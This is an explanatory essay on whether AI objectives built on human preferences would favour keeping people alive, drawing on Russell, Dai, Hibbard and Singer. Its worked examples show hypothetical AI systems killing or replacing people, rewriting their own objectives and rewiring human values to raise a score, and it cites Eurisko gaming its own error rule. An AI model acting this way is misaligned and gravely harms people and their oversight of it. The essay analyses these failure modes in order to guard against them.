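# Would an AI that serves people's preferences have reason to keep those people alive?

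## What do preference-based and person-affecting objectives ask an AI to do?

An AI system that makes plans needs an objective, which is a way of ranking the outcomes it could bring about. Many proposals base the objective on what people want or what is good for them. In one version, the best outcome is the one that best meets people's preferences. In another, the AI should do only what is good for particular people. Although nearly everyone wants to go on living, how safe these objectives are depends on how they treat people who have died and people who never come to exist. Philosophers disagree about both.

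Suppose a very capable machine has one instruction: leave no human preference unmet. About eight billion people are alive, their preferences conflict, and some of those preferences cost a great deal to meet. The machine might work for centuries without bringing the number of unmet preferences down to zero. But people who do not exist have no preferences, so a world without people contains no unmet ones, and for a machine with enough power that world may be much the cheaper to arrange. (The plan fails if a dead person's wish to have gone on living still counts as unmet. Whether it does is one of the main points in dispute.)

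The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), describes a similar case in which scientists order a superintelligent machine to make all people happy. Killing everyone would satisfy the order, because "every person is happy" is false only if someone is unhappy, and nobody would be left to be unhappy. Logicians call such a sentence vacuously true. Any goal of reducing a count of bad things to zero has the same flaw. A smaller example is Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries by revising its own rules. According to Yampolskiy, the program changed its rules so that making no errors rated as highly as making discoveries, and then did nothing for the rest of the night.

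In these debates, a preference ranks one possible outcome above another. Ana prefers that her village's school stay open rather than close. Her preference is satisfied if the school stays open and frustrated if it closes, whether or not she ever finds out. Satisfying a preference is therefore different from feeling pleasure. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* gives the example of a monk who fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling, which satisfies his preference even though it leaves him hungry.

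A preference-based objective ranks outcomes only by how well they satisfy people's preferences. A planner with such an objective would choose whichever of two dam sites better satisfied the villagers' preferences. It would also need a counted population, meaning the set of people whose preferences or interests go into the ranking. This could be the villagers alive today, or those villagers and all their descendants.

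On the person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. If a couple decide against having a child who would have been happy, their decision makes nothing worse on this view, because it is worse for nobody. On the impersonal view, an outcome can be better or worse without being so for any particular person. If an impersonal view values happy lives, the couple's decision is in one respect a loss, because the world has one fewer happy life.

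An objective can be both preference-based and impersonal. If it adds up the satisfied preferences of whoever comes to exist, each new contented person raises the score. A person-affecting objective need not mention preferences, since it can measure what is good for someone by their health or interests. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists preferences as one possible target for AI, alongside instructions, intentions, interests and values. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), developers in practice rely heavily on the preferences people reveal through their choices, although a consensus is emerging that these are not enough, because people may be misinformed or may want harmful things. Using better-informed preferences would address that complaint but would not settle which people the objective should count.

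### Russell's three principles and the preferentist theses

The best-known proposal for a preference-based objective comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. *Human Compatible* (Russell 2019) sets out three principles. The first is that the "machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." The second is that the machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are. The third is that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

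Russell uses "preferences" very broadly. If you watched two films, each showing in full detail a life you might lead, your preferences would include anything that could sway your choice between those lives, however far off in time. His later essay *If We Succeed* (2022) describes them as preferences among lotteries over complete futures, that is, gambles whose prizes are whole courses of history. How a result comes about therefore matters too. A robot that serves Harriet, who wants to climb Everest, should not carry her to the top, because she would miss out on the climb.

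This breadth favours keeping people alive, because their wishes to stay alive, to have grandchildren and to see humanity continue all count towards the score. The second principle, which makes the machine uncertain of its objective, also helps. A machine that is certain of its objective has no reason to listen when people tell it to stop, whereas an uncertain one can treat their objection as evidence that it has misjudged what they want. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell reports that such a machine never has an incentive to resist being switched off, at least in the simple models that researchers have analysed.

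The machine's uncertainty, though, is about what people prefer. It could learn every preference perfectly and still lack a rule for whose preferences to count, or for what happens to a preference when its holder dies. Russell acknowledges part of this problem: he calls the possibly vast number of people not yet born perhaps the most important complication in treating everyone equally, and he suspects that the theory of choosing between populations of different sizes lacks some fundamental axioms. He also considers the problem practical, because governments may well ask AI systems for climate policies that limit or reduce population. He warns that we may regret not having made more progress on the theory if the machines' calculations favor a tiny population of optimally happy people.

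"The survival of the human race is not a moral dilemma," Russell writes elsewhere. That is hard to dispute as a statement of what people want, but an objective built from their wants may not give the same answer. In a reply published in Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell describes a simple utilitarian AI that maximizes the sum of utilities for all humanity, and points out that it would respect the different values of, for instance, Chinese and American people. This works when the set of people is fixed. If the AI's own actions determine who exists, "all humanity" could refer to more than one group, and the sum has several possible meanings.

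Russell's proposal belongs to a wider family. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the family "preferentist" and describe it by four theses:

1. People's behaviour is well modelled as roughly maximizing the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility function (a number for each outcome) can represent.
2. Rational agency amounts to maximizing expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
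3. An AI system aligned with one person should act to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. An AI system aligned with several people should do the same for their aggregate preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues state the theses to reject them, and propose aligning AI with norms suited to its social role. The thesis about aggregation matters most for the question of survival. It uses the term "principals" for the people on whose behalf a system acts. An unborn person is not a principal in any ordinary sense, so the term already tilts the objective towards people who are alive.

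Neither the principles nor the theses describe how every present system works. Russell offers his principles as a guide for researchers, not as laws for machines to follow. Three years later, he wrote in *If We Succeed* that almost all AI systems of the time still used the approach he wanted to replace, in which the designer gives the machine a fixed objective. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the four theses a cluster of views, and most approaches to alignment assume two or more of them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots on people's comparisons of their answers, assumes that a reward function can model human preferences, but it does not tell a chatbot to maximize preference satisfaction across the world. Arguments about which actions would best serve that objective apply to a machine that actually pursues it.

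### Two acts and four verdicts

A world can end up with fewer people because existing people are killed or because possible people are never created, and the final state can be the same either way. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) compares a population of about ten billion very happy people with one of about ten trillion whose lives are barely acceptable. Most people rank the smaller, happier population higher. But people already living in the larger one may find a policy that leads to the smaller one repugnant, since it might involve a dying-out or a genocide. An objective that scores only the final state gives the same score to every route that leads there. An objective that scores the whole history can distinguish between routes, and there is reason to do so because people who are alive usually have preferences about being killed.

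Each act can receive one of four verdicts under a given objective. The verdict depends on how the outcome if the machine performs the act compares with the outcome if it does not, with everything else held the same.

| Verdict | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requires | The outcome with the act ranks higher. | "Have as few frustrated preferences as possible, over all time" requires never creating people, since every life contains some. |
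| Permits | The objective rules out neither outcome and does not rate them as equal. | "Make no one worse off", taken alone, permits never creating happy people and also permits creating them. |
| Is indifferent to | The two outcomes get exactly the same score. | "Maximize the welfare of people alive now" is indifferent to never creating people, if those alive are no better or worse off either way. |
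| Forbids | The outcome with the act ranks lower. | "Maximize the number of satisfied preferences" forbids ending people who would have had more of them, if nobody takes their place. |

In ordinary speech a required act is also a permitted one, but here each label covers only its own row. The difference between permission and indifference can matter a great deal. If a machine is indifferent between killing people and sparing them, any small gain breaks the tie, so it will kill them to save a little electricity. Under bare permission, the objective has not rated the two options as equal, and they can stay unranked after one of them improves slightly. A machine that assigns a single number to every outcome, as the second preferentist thesis recommends, has no room for bare permission, because for any two outcomes the numbers are equal or one is higher. If a philosopher holds only that we may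 let humanity die out, that view can therefore become much more dangerous when an engineer writes it as a utility function.

With four possible verdicts on each of the two acts, there are eight claims, and an argument for one does not by itself support the others. A person-affecting objective may treat never creating people as neutral and still forbid killing, on the ground that death is worse for the person who dies. Inferring "there is no reason to keep people alive" from "there is no reason to create people" therefore requires a further premise about death.

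Other things equal, an objective that maximizes total wellbeing forbids leaving happy lives unlived, but it could still favour replacement, which means ending existing people and creating others who do better by the objective's measure. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an AI Frontiers commentary hostile to utilitarianism, argues that such an objective could recommend getting rid of humans if AIs turn out to be sentient and to get more pleasure out of each watt. Preference-based objectives face the same problem. *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* points out that maximizing the summed preference satisfaction of whoever exists might favour killing everyone and creating people who are easier to please. Killing alone may lower that sum, while killing followed by creation raises it.

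### Objectives that misstate values and objectives that state them correctly

A natural explanation for the machine's behavior in the opening case is that somebody worded its instruction badly. Yampolskiy's other examples of ways to make all people happy include forced lobotomies, surgery to fix permanent smiles on every face and a daily cocktail of drugs. Gabriel gives the examples of King Midas and an AI system that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling for points without ever finishing the race. In each case, the designers or the king failed to say what they really wanted. Better wording would help, and so would a machine that tries to learn what they meant.

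Better wording solves only part of the problem. Aliman and Kester replace "happy" with "flourishing", a term from psychology that covers relationships, meaning and achievement as well as pleasant feelings. This rules out lobotomies and frozen smiles, but it still allows killing everyone, or a secret genocide that leaves a few flourishing survivors who never hear of it. Aliman and Kester attribute this to a utility function that leaves out how its designers feel now about the scenario. On their account, the objective is still misstated in a way, because the designers are appalled by these outcomes and a function that included their reaction would avoid them.

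Some designers, though, might mean exactly what they wrote. In 1945 the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that we aim to minimize suffering, and R. N. Smart replied that the surest way to do this would be to make the human race extinct. Russell, who retells the exchange, notes that the idea now comes up regularly in debates about AI. For a designer who also values other things, Smart's reply reveals a flaw in the wording. But if a designer believes on reflection that only suffering matters, a machine that chose extinction would have understood them correctly. Some people do accept human extinction. AI Frontiers cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with it because they expect AI to be morally superior. This is one person's guess about his colleagues and poor evidence for the percentage, but it would be surprising if the true number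 were zero.

There is also a formal reason to doubt that careful drafting can remove every unwelcome result. Philosophers have proved that no ranking of populations can meet all of a short list of plausible conditions, and *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) presents a theorem of this kind as a problem for AI objectives. One of the conclusions at stake is the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, some enormous population with lives barely worth living is better. Another is that a population can be better than one of the same size even though its people are less happy in total and less equal. Aliman and Kester reply that the theorem does not apply to rankings that depend on the mental states of whoever does the ranking. Even if that is right, such a ranking can change when those mental states change, so an AI able to influence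 what people feel would have some power over its own objective.

One way to tell the cases apart is to show the designers the result. If they say they never meant that, the machine needs a more accurate statement of their values. If they find that the result follows from what they believe, a more accurate statement will only make the machine produce it more reliably, and they must either accept the result or change their values.

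## Whose preferences should the objective count, and when does killing raise the score?

In May 2007 a user called DanielLC put a question to Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians. If preference utilitarianism is about making the world match people's preferences, wouldn't it be easier to change the preferences? The computer engineer Wei Dai took up the question in January 2010 in *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*, a short post on the forum LessWrong. Dai considers three objectives for a superintelligent AI. Each one adds up how well a whole history of the world satisfies certain people's preferences, and they differ only in the counted population. If u(i, w) stands for how well the history w satisfies person i, the three objectives are:

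- U(w) = the sum of u(i, w) over everyone who exists at any time in w.
- U′(w) = the sum of u(i, w) over everyone alive when the machine makes its decision.
- U″(w) = the sum of u(i, w) over everyone who was alive at one fixed date, T₀.

Under U, the machine's actions affect who is on the list as well as how satisfied those people are. It can raise the total by serving the people already on the list, by persuading them to like the world as it is, or by killing them and creating others who are easier to please.

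### Ten people and ten newcomers

Suppose each of ten living people would reach a satisfaction of 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, if the machine left them alone. If it kills them now, each ends up with 0.3, because some of what they wanted has already happened or will happen anyway. This assumes that the dead still count and that their unmet preferences lower their scores, which some philosophers deny. The machine could also create ten newcomers so easily pleased that each would reach 1.0.

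| Score | Leave the ten alone | Kill them | Kill them and create the newcomers | Create the newcomers and kill nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over all who ever live (U) | 6 | 3 | 13 | 16 |
| Average over all who ever live | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Sum over those alive at the decision (U′) | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Average over those alive at the end | 0.60 | undefined | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Killing alone lowers U from 6 to 3. Replacement raises it to 13, because the ten newcomers add 10 and the killing subtracts only 3. Replacement can raise U even if the newcomers aren't contented, which is a version of the Repugnant Conclusion that involves killing. For example, a hundred newcomers at 0.04 each would bring the total to 7, compared with 6 if the original ten were left alone.

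However, U scores the last column, creating the newcomers without killing anyone, above everything else in the table. A machine that follows U therefore has a reason to kill the ten only if they are in the way, for example by using land or energy that could support more newcomers. Sparing the ten is worth 3 points and each newcomer is worth 1, so killing them raises the score if it makes room for more than three extra newcomers. It probably would for a machine that is trying to turn all the resources it can reach into satisfied people.

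Averaging over everyone who ever lives makes replacement harder to justify. Ten newcomers would each have to exceed 0.9 to raise the average above 0.6. At 0.85 each, the average falls to 0.575, even though the sum rises from 6 to 11.5. This protection weakens as the number of newcomers grows, because the ten victims become a smaller part of the average. A hundred newcomers at 0.65 would raise the average to about 0.62.

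Averaging also goes wrong when nobody dies. Suppose the machine must add either ten people at 0.4 or one person at 0, whose every preference is frustrated. Adding the ten would lower the average to 0.50, while adding the one would lower it only to about 0.55, so the machine adds the one. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* lists a result of this type, the Sadistic Conclusion, in which adding a few horribly tortured people can be better than adding many people with good lives.

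The most dangerous score in the table is the average over those alive at the end of the period the machine plans for, which leaves out the victims completely. Replacing the ten with newcomers scores a perfect 1.00 and beats creating the newcomers alongside them, so killing raises the score even when there is room for everyone. Even without newcomers, if some of the ten are less satisfied than others, the machine can raise the average by killing the least satisfied person, then the next, until only the most satisfied one is left.

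### When nobody is left to count

If the machine kills the last survivor too, the average over those alive at the end becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The programmer could set the score to 0, making extinction the worst possible outcome, or to 1, on the ground that nobody is left with an unmet preference, making it the best. If the programmer specifies nothing, standard computer arithmetic returns a special value called "not a number", and any test of whether another score is larger or smaller than it comes out false. A simple search that replaces its current best plan only when it finds a larger score would therefore reject extinction if it had already considered another plan, but would keep extinction as its best plan if it considered that first.

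The same choice determines whether a machine told to make all people happy could succeed by killing them. Yampolskiy (2012), in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, adds that a superintelligence would consider only which method was fastest or used the fewest resources. A programmer can rule out killing everyone by requiring that at least one person exist, but the machine could then meet its goal by leaving a single happy survivor.

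Minimizing a total, as in Popper's proposal to minimize suffering, is different because it involves no division. An empty world contains zero suffering, and Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, expect a machine with that goal to look for a painless way to kill all humans. Since the goal already gives an empty world a score, the designers would have to change the goal itself, not add a missing rule.

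### Why a machine that counts the living would rewrite itself

Under U′, replacing the ten with newcomers does not raise the score. When the machine decides whether to kill the ten, the newcomers don't exist yet, so U′ doesn't count their preferences. Leaving the ten alone scores 6 and killing them scores 3, however happy the newcomers would be.

The list changes whenever someone is born or dies, and this can change which outcome scores higher. Suppose the ten want to keep a forest, and each scores 0.6 if it stands and 0.4 if it is cleared. Over the next thirty years, fifteen more people will be born who would rather have farmland, and each of them scores 0.4 if the forest stands and 0.6 if it is cleared. Today the machine counts only the ten, so keeping the forest wins by 6 to 4. In thirty years it will count all twenty-five (assuming the ten are still alive), and clearing the forest will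 win by 13 to 12.

A capable machine can predict that it will later decide to clear the forest, which would be a mistake by the list it uses today. It can prevent that mistake by changing its program so that it always counts the people alive today. This change replaces U′ with U″, and T₀ is the date it happens. This is the time inconsistency in the post's title, because the machine's current objective gives it a reason to stop following that same objective later.

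Forbidding the machine to edit its own code would not remove the reason. The machine could still put the forest under laws that nobody can repeal, or build a second machine with a fixed list. It could also prevent the fifteen from being born, which would not lower the score under U′ unless the ten want children or want somebody to come after them.

Mitchell Porter objected in the comments on Dai's post that an AI would have to be badly programmed to rewrite itself like this. U′ uses different lists on different dates and U″ uses the same list on every date, so they are different functions, and Porter argued that "current utility function" is ambiguous when the function depends on time. The objection is good, but accepting it brings back the original problem. "Maximize U′" could mean two things. The machine might rank whole histories by today's list, in which case rewriting itself to freeze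 that list scores higher. Or it might score each future date by the list for that date and add up the scores. The second kind of machine has no reason to freeze the list, but it does have a reason to replace people, because once the ten are dead, only the newcomers are on the list, and each later date scores 10 instead of 6.

People's preferences can also stop counting without those people dying. Another commenter under the post described such a case in reply to Stuart Armstrong, who had suggested judging actions by people's present preferences and adding a penalty for deaths. The commenter imagined an AI that saves someone's life by cryonic freezing, which means storing the body at a very low temperature in the hope of reviving it later. A frozen person has no current preferences, so the AI can then disregard that person completely. Under U′, the person's wish to wake up counts when the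 AI decides whether to freeze them, but it may not count when the AI decides whether to revive them.

### What is wrong with a fixed date

U″ is stable. The machine cannot add anyone to the list by creating them or remove anyone by killing them. Dai worries that the whole future of the universe would then depend on the preferences of whoever was alive at an arbitrary moment. The moment is arbitrary even by the machine's own standards, since it is just the date on which the machine rewrote itself.

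Two commenters were content with this outcome. One, wedrifid, answered Dai's worry by pointing out that many people alive now have altruistic preferences that could take future people into account. The other, jimmy, wanted the AI to serve jimmy's own preferences, which already include some concern for others, and regarded any further weight for other people as a matter of cooperation. On this view, the right people to count are those with whom the AI's designers can easily trade.

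Both replies protect people born after T₀ only through the preferences of the people on the list. If a child is born the day after, killing her lowers the score only as far as the listed people object. They would object strongly, since her parents are among them. Two centuries later, the people on the list may all be dead, and the machine will still be using their preferences about their distant descendants. Many of them probably wanted humanity to continue, but few had any wish about the particular people alive by then. A machine could satisfy the general wish while killing one generation and replacing it with another. The fixed list therefore protects the people on it from replacement, but it protects later people only where those on the list cared about them as individuals.

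### Hibbard's agent

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), designed an AI agent around a fixed list. It has two stages. The first is a program that observes people and learns a model of the world, including a model of each person's values, without acting on the world itself. The second stage acts. To evaluate a possible future, it lets the model of each listed person explore a simulation of that future and give it a rating between 0 and 1. The score of the future is

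(1/|D|) × the sum of f(rating of d) over every person d in D,

where D is an explicit list of the humans alive when the acting agent is created and |D| is their number. The function f gives more credit for raising a low rating than for raising a high one. If f is the square root, moving someone from 0.1 to 0.2 adds more than twice as much as moving someone from 0.8 to 0.9.

Hibbard fixes D at the start so that the agent has no motive to create new humans whose preferences are easier to satisfy. He also fixes the values that the agent consults, because an agent that asked people for their ratings after it had acted could raise the score by changing their values. Muehlhauser and Helm expect this of a machine that maximizes desire satisfaction. It might rewire everyone to want only to lie quietly on the ground. People's present desires are partly incoherent and often conflict, so rewriting them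 could be easier than building a world that satisfies them. In the ten-person case, a machine that fixed the list of people but not their values could raise the total from 6 to 10 without killing anyone.

An agent that includes the values of later dates in its calculation needs a rule for people who will be dead by then. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, keeps them on the list and sets their ratings to 0. Deleting them could lead the agent to cause the deaths of people whose ratings are low. Ignoring f, suppose nine people have ratings of 0.7 and one has a rating of 0.2, so the average is 0.65. Killing the unhappy person raises the average to 0.70 if that person is deleted from the list, but lowers it to 0.63 if they stay on it with a rating of 0.

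The score of zero for a dead person is a stipulation, and it protects people only in proportion to how satisfied they are. If someone rates every possible future at 0, killing them doesn't lower their part of the score, so their only protection is the low rating other people give to a future in which they are killed.

Hibbard also considers scoring a future by the lowest rating anyone gives it, an idea he takes from John Rawls's theory of justice, which gives priority to the worst off. With this rule, neither way of handling death works. If the dead count as 0, one death can hold the score at 0 whatever the agent does for the living. If the dead are left out, the agent can raise the lowest rating by killing the person who gave it. This is one reason Hibbard prefers an average that gives extra weight to low ratings.

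Hibbard argues in the 2012 paper that his agent would not cause human extinction as a side effect of its plans. "Every sane human assigns nearly minimal value to human extinction," he writes, so the average will be nearly minimal too, and the agent acts only to raise that average. A few people do welcome extinction, but their high ratings would barely change the average. The argument is convincing if the agent has accurate models of people's values and makes accurate predictions, though Hibbard says he has no proof that the agent avoids all unintended behaviour.

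The argument also offers much less protection against smaller killings. If there are ten people at 0.6 and the agent kills one, who then counts as 0, the total rises if each of the other nine goes above about 0.67, still leaving f aside. With eight billion people on the list, each survivor would need only a tiny gain. The survivors' objections count against the plan, and since their models explore the future before it happens, the agent would find it harder to raise the total by killing someone secretly. But a victim whom nobody much likes may not draw enough objections to be protected.

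### Russell on the size of the population

Hibbard later noted, in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019), that his agent and Russell's book both address an AI that changes the size of the human population. Hibbard supplies a list, while Russell describes the disagreement about population size and asks for it to be resolved.

He begins with Thanos, the villain of the film *Avengers: Infinity War*, who believes that halving the population would make the survivors more than twice as happy. Russell calls this a naïve calculation that gives utilitarianism a bad name. He then turns to Henry Sidgwick, who concluded in 1874 that the right population size is the one that maximizes total happiness, and to Derek Parfit, who showed in 1984 that this reasoning can lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. For any number of very happy people, it seems better to have twice as many who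 are very slightly less happy, and repeating that step leads to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. Russell cites China's one-child policy of 1979 as a real decision about population size, and he expects machines with enough foresight to consider such actions too. If larger populations turn out to be better, he says, we will have to work much harder at moving beyond Earth.

Sidgwick's question about the best size and Thanos's method of reaching it come apart in the ten-person case. If the machine kills five of the ten and creates nobody, the verdict depends on how it counts the victims:

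- If each victim keeps a score of 0.3, the five survivors must rise above 0.9 each before the total exceeds 6.
- If each victim counts as 0, the survivors would need more than 1.2, which is impossible on a scale that stops at 1.
- If the machine averages over those alive at the end, any rise above 0.6 is enough.

A one-child policy can lead to the same number of people as killing, without any victims. An objective that still counts the victims' preferences after they die will reliably score the two methods differently, but one that counts only the survivors' preferences will do so only if the survivors prefer one method to the other.

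### Updating the list, or freezing it

Unlike wedrifid and jimmy, Hibbard wants the preferences that the machine serves to change over time. He thinks people would see it as a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world by values humanity had outgrown, and asks whether we would want today's world run by the prejudices of past centuries. His agent therefore has to relearn people's values from time to time and add new people to the list. As one approach, he suggests admitting anyone the current members agree is human, which could include beings created in new ways. Newcomers' protection would then depend on the good judgment of the people already on the list.

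Updating also brings back the time inconsistency. Hibbard makes the updates part of the agent's definition, so it carries them out even if they don't serve its present objective. But he recognizes that the agent may calculate that removing the updates would serve that objective better. He calls this an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition. Dealing with the dead raises the same problem. If the agent removes people from its objective only after they have actually died, and before it begins its next calculation, it gains no motive to kill them, but removing them conflicts with maximizing expected utility. Keeping them in the objective at 0 avoids that conflict. To address the wider inconsistency, the book proposes an agent that models itself as well as its surroundings.

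niplav (2023), a blogger critical of preference utilitarianism, argues that counting only existing preferences has another drawback, because it pushes the machine to keep those preferences from changing. The argument starts from AI researcher Steve Omohundro's observation that if you want something and expect to go on acting on your wants, you have a reason to keep wanting it, since you are less likely to get it after you change your mind. Anyone with a stable preference therefore also prefers to keep it. A machine that serves existing preferences must serve these as well, so it must discourage people from changing their minds, even when the change would be moral growth.

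The argument is weaker when the machine is powerful. Ana wants her village's school to stay open. It matters that she goes on caring about the school if she has to defend it herself, but not if the machine will keep it open anyway. Many people's existing preferences also include wanting to learn and to be corrected when they are wrong. niplav doubts that the problem will arise in practice, because human preferences are probably not consistent enough to be stable. Instead of freezing people, a machine with a fixed list of preferences could also let them develop new values and keep serving the old ones.

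### Counting everyone who could exist

One way to avoid choosing a date is to count everyone, including people who might have existed but never will. Dai mentions that the economist Robin Hanson favours something like this, and asks how one would weigh so many preferences. A commenter called RobinZ pointed out that if every logically possible set of preferences gets equal weight, they cancel out, because each has an exact opposite. Hanson replied that this makes the rule impotent but not wrong. One could break the tie by creating the creatures that existing creatures would like to exist and then satisfying their preferences, but the preferences of those who already exist would then decide the outcome again.

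Hanson thinks of morality as a deal and asks how widely it should extend. In his comments on the post, he warned that leaving anyone out may be a slippery slope. First we ignore possible creatures, then future ones, then animals, then people whose values we dislike, until only the AI project's members and their friends count. But he would weight creatures by what they have to offer and how much others with something to offer care about them. One reply was that once an all-powerful AI exists, nobody else has anything to offer it. Dai took Hanson's view to mean that people's weights would depend on how much they had helped create the AI, and on how much those helpers cared about everyone else.

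Counting possible people is dangerous for the people now alive because they no longer have a special place in the objective. niplav imagines that genes partly determine how strongly people want to have been born, and that we can select for those genes. If the objective counts possible people, we should then increase the population as fast as we can with people who have that wish. They might not enjoy their lives much, because people can want to exist without being happy. The being that most strongly prefers to exist might not even be human. niplav suggests an intricate web of diamond the size of a bacterium. If a machine could sustain an enormous number of these with the space and energy that one person uses, replacing any living person with them would raise the score.

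Each way of counting has serious drawbacks, but hedging between them can also lead the machine to kill. To hedge, it would assign a probability to each moral theory and choose the action with the highest expected moral value. Russell mentions this proposal but doubts that it makes sense to give moral theories probabilities as we do tomorrow's weather. He adds that theories can differ vastly in what they recommend, so people have to work out which of them avoid unacceptable consequences before entrusting such decisions to machines. In the ten-person case, suppose the machine is unsure whether to use U or to count only the ten. Leaving the ten alone scores 6 either way, while killing and replacing them scores 13 under U and 3 otherwise. The machine will kill them if it gives U a probability above 30%. If it could create a million newcomers instead of ten, a probability of just over three in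 a million would be enough.

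## Does killing people frustrate their preferences or remove them?

In the last section, each of the ten people the machine killed kept a score of 0.3 because we assumed that the wishes cut short by killing still counted as unmet. A lot depends on that assumption. Suppose Ana wants to go on living and the machine kills her painlessly in her sleep. It may have acted against what she wants, or it may have left no want unmet, because Ana no longer wants anything.

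### Singer's rule and the people it leaves out

Preference utilitarians hold that we should do whatever best satisfies the preferences of everyone our actions affect. The philosopher Peter Singer was for many years their best-known defender. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, quotes Singer's rule about killing from *Practical Ethics*. Singer holds that acting against any being's preference is wrong unless contrary preferences outweigh it, so killing a person who prefers to go on living is wrong, other things being equal.

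A being without that preference gets no direct protection from the rule. In *Taking Life*, Singer (2011) applies this to animals that are conscious but not self-conscious. They feel pleasure and pain but have no idea of themselves as existing over time, so they cannot want a longer life. Singer argues that if a farmer kills a flock of such animals in their sleep and raises a similar flock in its place, this is no different, as far as the animals' own awareness goes, from one flock falling asleep and waking up. He calls such animals replaceable. McMahan defines this as meaning that it can be permissible to kill one painlessly if you also create another whose life will contain at least as much good as the victim's remaining life would have.

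Singer accepts that the same must hold for human beings at a similar mental level, including newborn infants. He also uses this point against people who defend meat-eating by saying that it brings more animals into existence. He argues that they would have to accept a system in which parents clone each child as an organ donor, with the clone's genes altered so that its mind never develops beyond an infant's.

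One commentator on the chapter replied that animals have more plans than this. A cow walking towards greener grass wants to get there, and killing her on the way frustrates that desire even if she has no concept of death. This is a good reply, but it protects the cow only briefly, because a machine could wait until she had eaten and lain down before killing her.

The rule also gives little protection to adults who have stopped wanting to live. Suppose a severely depressed man wants nothing from the future, although he would recover within a year and be glad to be alive. Killing him now would frustrate none of his preferences. It would frustrate his family's, but then his safety depends on having a family who care. A designer could have the machine also count the preferences he will have once he recovers. But those preferences will exist only if the machine spares him, just as a new person's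 preferences will exist only if the machine creates that person. The designer would need a reason to count the man's future preferences and not the new person's.

The rule can permit killing even someone who badly wants to live, because contrary preferences can outweigh theirs. In *What's the Point of Self-consciousness?*, Zuolo (2016) argues that Singer cannot rule out in theory a case where one person's stronger preferences require another person's death. Zuolo also argues that Singer's theory cannot reliably forbid secret killings, since nobody else learns of the death and becomes afraid.

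### Singer's changes of mind about replacement

In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Singer rejected replacement because it seemed to assume that we can benefit a being that doesn't exist. Four years later, in the first edition of *Practical Ethics*, he accepted it for sentient beings that are not self-conscious. According to *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (1995), he tentatively suggested using two versions of utilitarianism. The version for merely conscious beings would add up all the welfare there could be, while the version for self-conscious beings would count only individuals who already exist or will exist whatever we decide. Singer dropped this suggestion in the second edition (1993) because he had come to think that preference utilitarianism distinguished sharply enough between the two kinds of beings without it.

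The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had doubted that it could in his review of the first edition. He asked why, if other people's preferences can outweigh someone's desire to live, new preferences created to replace that desire can't outweigh it too. In the ten-person case, the sum over everyone who ever lives gave the result Hart expected.

Singer replied that creating a preference and then satisfying it is not in itself an improvement. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water to drink. He compared a new preference to a debit in a ledger, which satisfying the preference only cancels. On this view, new people whose preferences are all satisfied only bring their own balances back to zero, so creating them can't make up for killing someone. In a published comment on the chapter, Leslie Francis objected that a utilitarian should let large enough credits elsewhere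 outweigh a debit, and that Singer had not explained why they can't.

The debit view also implies that it would have been better if none of us had been born, because nobody gets everything they want and so every life leaves a small debit. Singer himself calls this a serious objection. To avoid it, he adds a second kind of value that doesn't depend on preferences. He thinks a universe of people who enjoy love, friendship and meaningful work is better than one that never contains any sentient life.

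McMahan argues that this addition undoes Singer's defence against Hart. If the value of a new life can make up for the unmet wishes in that life, then the value of enough new lives can make up for one person's unmet wish to go on living. Singer could avoid this by giving preferences absolute priority over the other kind of value. But then no amount of love or happiness could justify creating a person who would have even one unmet wish, which brings back the conclusion Singer wanted to avoid. McMahan's own answer is a moral constraint against killing people, rather than a way of adding up value.

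Singer has since moved to hedonistic utilitarianism, which values pleasure and the absence of pain. McMahan finds the discussion of replacement in Singer's 2014 book with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek brief and inconclusive, while Zuolo thinks the hedonistic account endorses replacement even more clearly. McMahan points out that the change need not matter much, because either kind of utilitarian can reject replacement by counting only individuals who exist or will exist anyway. Both will have trouble rejecting it if they also count the welfare of newcomers.

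### Which preferences does killing get in the way of?

Some of a person's preferences give them no reason to stay alive. The Roman poet Lucretius argued that death cannot be bad because the dead want nothing and so cannot be frustrated. In reply, the philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished two kinds of desire in *The Makropulos Case* (1973). Pomona College's *Is Immortality Good?* (2023) illustrates both. You want a good night's sleep, or freedom from pain, provided that you are alive, so Williams calls these desires conditional. He calls a desire categorical if it gives you something to be alive for, such as the desire to accomplish something or to see the Grand Canyon.

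A person whose only desire is to have no pain while she lives loses nothing she wants by dying, though it is a further question whether death satisfies that desire or only cancels it. A person who wants to see the Grand Canyon has a reason to stay alive until she has seen it. Williams calls desires of this second kind categorical, and concludes, against Lucretius, that people who have them can reasonably regard death as an evil.

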